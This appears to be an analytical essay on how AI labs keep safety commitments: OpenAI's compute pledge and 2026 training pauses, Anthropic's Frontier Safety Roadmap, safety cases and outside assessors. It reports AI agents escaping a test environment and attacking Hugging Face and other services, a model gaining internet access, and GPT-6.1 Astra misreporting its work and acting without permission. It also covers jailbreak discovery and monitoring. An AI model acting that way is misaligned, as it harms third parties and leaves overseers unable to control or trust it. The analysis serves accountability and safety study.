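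Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

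Even so, it's hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. A share of 1–2% is too low on either of the last two readings in the table, at least for the first year, but it fits a schedule that leaves most of the computing for the end of the four years, in July 2027.

After disbanding the team, OpenAI also gave a broader account of who the compute was for. In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", and OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant this. The original announcement partly supports him, since it mentions many teams. But it also describes the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise without giving any more compute to the researchers who study smarter-than-human AI.

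Pledging computing power was sensible because a company can easily count the chip-hours each team uses, whereas nobody could say in 2023 what results the research should produce by a given date. OpenAI could have made the pledge one of the easiest safety promises to verify by publishing a schedule, a list of the teams that counted, and the amount it started from (or showing that amount to an auditor). It also needed to set aside the promised share of the quarterly budget before anyone else could bid for it. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its chips, and that access got worse after he fell out with Altman in November 2023, though one of them said the problem had existed from the start. If the pledge had worked as a target, the team wouldn't have depended so much on his influence.

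### Anthropic's list of dated goals

Anthropic (2026) is much more specific in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. It introduced the list with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic wants the Roadmap to force progress on work that needs several departments with different managers. The public version is redacted, but the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees get the complete text.

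Anthropic's policy calls the goals "no hard commitments", as GovAI notes, but adds that falling short would reflect poorly on the company. Anthropic can change the goals at any time, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes that includes even the correction of a mistyped deadline. The latest entries are from 19 October 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the old wording of each goal, often with a statement of how confident the company was of succeeding. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company planned with what it later said it had done.

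| Goal | First deadline | Outcome according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April | Met on 29 March |
| Complete the first phase of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July | Met |
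| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution | 1 October | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The two goals due on 1 April were modest. Anthropic had to choose some projects and write a report, and had said it was highly confident of doing both. The report was about how long to keep customers' data. By arrangement, Anthropic keeps no data for some customers, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic had promised to publish a new goal within six weeks of finishing the report or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, because it had already started a major project on data retention for certain future models, and other internal processes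 would keep that project moving.

This may be true, but outsiders lost a deadline for judging the project. Anthropic could also hardly have broken the original promise, since either answer would have fulfilled it. One of its two new policy goals has the same weakness. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic will either publish proposals on how governments could influence the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

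On the same day in May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the secure research environment by four and a half months. It had decided to use the staff and money for a broad programme of security improvements instead. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to outside networks, would be practical within one or two years.

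The delay looks better in hindsight. The first phase required only an inventory of components and an initial analysis of costs and timelines, but by October Anthropic had also built prototype environments to test how much the restrictions would slow people down. It now plans to run models in isolated environments soon, so the work seems to have resolved some of its doubts. But Anthropic did little on the physical security controls in the wider project.

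### The goals due in July and October

Anthropic counts its *Advanced AI Framework* as meeting the July policy goal. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. It is dated June, so it was on time. It is harder to judge whether the proposals were "ambitious", as the goal required, because Anthropic hadn't defined the word.

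The October goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and made more use of interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings. It also tested whether its assessments could catch models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, but less extensively than planned. It stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

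Stopping a check that finds nothing new may be a good use of discretion, but the unfinished testing is a clearer shortfall. Anthropic had given only moderate confidence to the interpretability work in its alignment assessments, but high confidence to the other parts, which apparently included this testing. On 19 October it retired the whole goal, saying it wanted more time to reflect on which goals work best for alignment. The Roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, although a general goal to monitor internal AI development by January 2027 includes watching for concerning behaviour by AI models.

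Anthropic had already loosened one part of the goal in July, calling the change a clarification. It had originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If staff revised the text on 1 March and deployed the first such model on 1 August, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 October.

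The most impressive result is the goal Anthropic met early. It wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who get past its safeguards. Anthropic compared its automated system with the participants on eight questions, each tested against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the participants took weeks or months.

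This goal included a clear comparison with people outside the company, which makes the claim of success more credible than "broadly achieved". But a comparison with the best single submission doesn't account for everything hundreds of people found, since a weaker jailbreak may reveal a different flaw. The reported comparison also covers only biological weapons, though the goal included chemical ones. Anthropic has promised to publish more details. The result measures how well the company finds jailbreaks, and the company still has to fix them.

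### How the ASL-3 goal moved departments

Holden Karnofsky bases his case for public goals largely on Anthropic's preparations for ASL-3, the stricter protections it activated in May 2025. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Besides inventing a better classifier, Anthropic had to build it into the systems that serve customers, keep it fast and cheap to run, and update it. Staff also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Anthropic's models on other platforms ran the same classifiers. Any department doing this work could have left a gap by putting its own priorities first. Staff could object to a decision that endangered the goal because everyone knew that the company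 had publicly declared it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also met regularly with the departments involved.

Karnofsky is less sure about the security half of ASL-3. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. A model is a very large file, so these limits can make stealing one slow enough to notice. Copying a terabyte takes under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. He thinks the limits were a reasonable choice, but worries that they drew attention away from many smaller, duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to stop skilled employees from stealing a model.

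The later levels were even less useful as guidance because they looked out of reach. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or continue making gradual improvements. Karnofsky concluded that a good goal has to be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning the company is unlikely to regret it when circumstances change.

Karnofsky's account is useful because he saw the work from inside, but he also led the rewrite he is defending. Even he isn't certain that the jailbreak protections deserved all the effort that went into them. ASL-3 is also an imperfect precedent for the Roadmap, which, unlike the old policy, carries no threat of having to stop. Karnofsky argues that most of the pressure came from a clear public goal with leaders' support, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can still provide enough of it. The early success with jailbreaks is consistent with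 his view. But Anthropic chose that goal when it already had a promising technical approach, and might have finished just as quickly without a public deadline.

### What goal-setting research adds

In 2002 Locke and Latham summarised 35 years of research on specific, difficult goals, covering more than 40,000 people and about 100 kinds of task. Across the main reviews, such goals raised performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations compared with telling people to do their best. The average person with such a goal therefore did better than roughly 66–79% of people told to do their best.

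One of the best-known goal-setting studies took place in Oklahoma, where drivers were loading logging trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. When their company gave them a goal of 94%, loads eventually rose to around 90%. A load's weight is easy to measure and is almost exactly what the company cares about, but most safety work has no measure like that.

The research supports the first two parts of Karnofsky's test. Performance generally rises with the difficulty of a goal as long as people can reach it and are committed to it. Once a goal is beyond anyone's ability, making it harder doesn't keep increasing effort, which fits his description of the levels above ASL-3.

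Goals also help less when the work is complex. In experiments with US Air Force trainees learning a simulated air traffic control task, a difficult performance goal early in training interfered with learning. Later studies found that people facing an unfamiliar task do better with a learning goal, such as discovering several ways to approach it. Anthropic's first phase for the secure research environment resembled a learning goal because it was meant to find out what such an environment would need and cost. A learning goal might also suit alignment research, where nobody knows which methods will work.

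The main challenge to this research is *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman. It argues that managers and scholars recommend goals too freely and ignore their side effects, including narrow attention, excessive risk-taking and cheating. In one experiment it cites, people proofread a paragraph that had both grammar and content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct only one kind. Karnofsky worries that the ASL-3 goal had a very similar effect, leading Anthropic to neglect broader security.

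In another experiment, by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people made words from sets of letters and reported their own scores. Those with specific goals were more likely to overstate their scores, especially when they had narrowly missed. A company that has nearly met a goal is in much the same position as those people, which is a reason to have someone outside Anthropic decide whether "broadly achieved" is accurate. There is no evidence that Anthropic has misreported its results.

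Locke and Latham replied the same year, asking in an article whether their critics had "abandoned good scholarship". They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and misrepresenting studies, and pointed out that they had themselves written about the pitfalls of goals. They argued that most of the failures came from badly chosen goals or poor management, and that organisations can't do without goals.

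The reply is a convincing defence of goals in general, and the critics' examples of corporate disasters don't show how often goals do harm. But it's less helpful for safety work that nobody can measure. If a security goal leads staff to neglect training, managers can add a training goal, but they can't easily add one for discovering dangers nobody has thought of, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom identified. Most of the experiments also involved individuals doing short tasks, so the results may not apply to a company's year-long safety programme.

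Anthropic's largest remaining goal is meant to avoid the narrow focus of ASL-3. By July 2027 the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements, and in October it added the physical security of its datacentres to the programme. A list directs attention to more problems than a single measure does, but departments may do the easy items first and leave the hard ones undone. Anthropic says that security depends on the weakest link. If it completed 45 of 50 improvements, an attacker could still exploit a gap left by one of the other five.

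### Who sets the goals and grades them

GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic is effectively "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The problem is smallest for the jailbreak goal, which had a numerical comparison, and largest for goals such as publishing ambitious proposals. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having an outside reviewer agree in advance on what would count as success and then check the result.

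In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues more broadly that the arrangement depends on trust, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He doubts anything in it will significantly constrain the company. The public archive makes changes visible but can't prevent them. Anthropic's reasons for postponing the research environment were plausible, but a company that had fallen behind could have given the same ones.

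GovAI still thinks the Roadmap is valuable, because near-term goals make it easier to judge whether a company's longer-term plans are realistic. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy committed Anthropic to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals once it reached the threshold for automated research. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold. It had expected to accomplish most of its goals by the time AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It thought this was plausible as soon as early 2027, but the broad security programme isn't due until July 2027.

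GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. It considers this a fairly easy way to increase accountability. A minimum would be especially useful for alignment because Anthropic has struggled to choose a good dated goal there, and researchers could change direction without losing their resources. It would also make it harder to quietly move people from safety research to a product launch.

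OpenAI's experience shows how precisely a company would have to word a compute pledge. A promise of "significant investment" would be worthless, and even "10% of our computing power" would leave room for argument. A better version would reserve 10% of the chip hours the company uses each quarter for jobs run by named alignment teams, and have an auditor publish the actual share. If the company used 50 million chip hours in a quarter, those teams would be entitled to five million. They could still waste the hours on unimportant experiments, so the company would need experts to judge the research. But an outsider could tell within three months, rather than after four years, whether the teams had received what they were promised.

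## OpenAI's release and training pauses in 2026

As written, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter than a compute pledge or a Roadmap goal, because a model that reaches one of the framework's levels can't go ahead without adequate safeguards. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, slowed work on one model and held back the release of another, but only one of these decisions clearly followed from a level in the framework.

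### What the High and Critical levels require

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model low, medium, high or critical. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, the company could release only models rated low or medium, and the board could reverse the leadership's decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the framework's second version, which kept two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could worsen existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open unprecedented routes and needs safeguards during development too. Staff write one report on whether a model has reached a level and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports before advising the company's leaders.

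These levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI left other dangers, such as models that undermine their own safeguards, as subjects for research because they didn't yet meet its criteria, which include being measurable. The framework therefore had no level for models taking unauthorised actions, the problem behind most of the 2026 pauses.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI combines benchmarks with expert assessments because no single score is enough to determine whether a model fits either description.

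### Levels that OpenAI couldn't confirm

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. Precautionary safeguards block some legitimate work even if the model turns out to be harmless, but without them a dangerous model would be left unprotected while staff waited for better evidence.

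On 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it also couldn't rule out the higher level, Critical, for the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest.

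Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. But the requirement applies only once a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI merely suspected that Astra had. It acted on that suspicion, as Anthropic had done when it activated ASL-3. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

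OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have learned about some of them in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

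The delay to Astra's release came before the Critical designation, while OpenAI was still unsure about the level and was building safeguards. The designation didn't add to the delay. OpenAI announced in the same post that the safeguards were already good enough, and the rollout began two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI also had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitors to catch the requests it didn't refuse. OpenAI didn't say in the post what refusal rate would have been too low, so the rate worked as an indicator rather than a threshold. The company also restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios'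 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### What OpenAI stopped, and why

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had restricted another model that summer, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

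| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that existing tests hadn't covered | OpenAI restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring |
| After the July attack | Model runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and two weeks of training on upcoming models | The attack | Work resumed in stages under stricter security |
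| 7 August | Astra work below the new security requirements | Possible Critical capability | Work resumed as it met the requirements |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned training run | The attack and Astra's test results | OpenAI restarted it under new requirements |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
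| 28 September (date reported) | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI planned to train the same base model further |

The training in the table is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and OpenAI rewards the results it wants. Both broad pauses followed incidents rather than a model reaching a preset level. InfoCom reports that the news site TechCrunch linked OpenAI's pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

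OpenAI doesn't say who made these decisions in its three posts about Astra in August and September. It writes "we" and doesn't name an executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The company's leaders probably made the decisions, since the framework gives them final authority. But the posts don't show whether the advisory group recommended the pauses or wanted longer ones, or whether the board committee intervened.

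*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. A manager in charge of both can stop a training run without a dispute between departments, but is also responsible for the research that a pause delays. The US Navy's submarine safety programme deliberately keeps these responsibilities separate.

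OpenAI's conditions for resuming were only partly clear. Before restarting its largest run, it wanted to train and test models on a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements, but it didn't say in its announcement what results had satisfied it. About three weeks later, a model, not necessarily in the same run, gained internet access, so the new requirements still left gaps.

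After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut frontier training off from the internet before resuming it on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding is weaker than finding no route at all, and it depends on how good the attacking agents were.

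OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

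For smaller pauses, OpenAI introduced a more specific rule in August. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff still use their judgment, but the work stops if they remain unsure. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It seems to have worked in September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports OpenAI's account that a monitor detected the incident.

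### The model that got worse

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't among the models whose training it had paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

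Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Jain compares the model with its predecessor and mentions no preset limit. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and this decision is consistent with that promise. The quoted passages don't identify who made the decision.

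Unlike a fixed limit such as xAI's, a comparison with the previous model can catch any measurable decline in safety. But it can preserve a poor standard if the previous model was already too dangerous. Unless the company decides in advance how much decline it will tolerate, someone still has to judge whether a small decline matters.

OpenAI also gave up relatively little by making this decision. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and it planned to reuse the new model's base. Sam Altman described the decision as part of normal business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The case is therefore a limited guide to what OpenAI would do if a model that customers badly wanted failed a safety test. However, Mowshowitz thought the decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage by leaving Anthropic with the strongest model.

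### From proving danger to proving safety

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed a stricter default under which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

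Before OpenAI's proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as development. The proposal matters because a leading developer wanted to apply this requirement to its own training runs.

A safety case shifts the burden of proof from people who want to stop to people who want to continue. Suppose a smaller test run gives a model 300 chances to attack the systems around it, and the model takes none of them. If training continues unless someone finds a problem, the full run goes ahead. But by the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 1,000 attacks in a run with 100,000 similar tasks. Under the proposed default, the team has to explain why that risk is acceptable, perhaps by showing that the isolation and monitoring would stop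 those attacks. Before the Challenger launch, NASA instead put the burden on worried engineers to show that launching was unsafe.

The people who write a safety case usually want the run to continue, so they have a reason to present the evidence favourably. To counter this, OpenAI has several senior leaders review the case and lets each of them veto the run, so a reviewer's discretion can only make the decision more cautious. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists the reviewers as the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

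The vetoes help more if the reviewers think independently. Suppose each of the three would reject 30% of unsafe runs. If their judgments were independent, 66% of unsafe runs would be rejected by at least one reviewer, but if they all relied on the same evidence and reasoning, the figure would stay close to 30%. Independent reviewers would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly rejected 5% of safe runs, the three together would stop about 14%. Two of the three posts IT之家 lists are in research, and Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that they aren't all at one level of management.

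OpenAI also wants performance reviews to hold the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a reason to take safety work seriously, but it could also reward persuasive safety cases more than sound ones. The guidelines include some firmer rules, such as automatically pausing a run if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers are also expected to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific thresholds that would block a run.

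The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release to customers. This limit matters because, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case applies to a given context. A model that is safe in an isolated training environment may not be safe once employees connect it to the company's code. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as well as the safety review before each new stage. It had therefore adopted at least part of the proposal, though its description doesn't specify how convincing a case must be to pass.

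A safety case also depends on staff being willing to point out its weaknesses, and OpenAI's guidelines ask for dissenting views in advance. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, even though people in safety roles see risks before anyone else. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't resolve that dispute without the evidence from the company's investigation. But even a justified dismissal could discourage dissent if the remaining staff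 don't know what the rules allow.

### The White House accord and outside assessors

On 29 September Donald Trump signed an accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety, so the external auditor may have been the larger change for the company.

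On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but points out that Altman had made a stronger promise on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

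Apollo's part is an example of how the assessments can test a safety case. Its team of six will spend four months investigating four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

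Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter employees from reporting that a safety case left out an inconvenient result. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

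Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared capability thresholds would apply a similar burden of proof to the whole industry. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed a threshold, as InfoCom reported on 1 December. Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI said its own pause had caused. OpenAI also said it didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards.

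For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor a model. This is sensible because OpenAI's own safeguards rely heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Such criteria could also be hard to meet, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.
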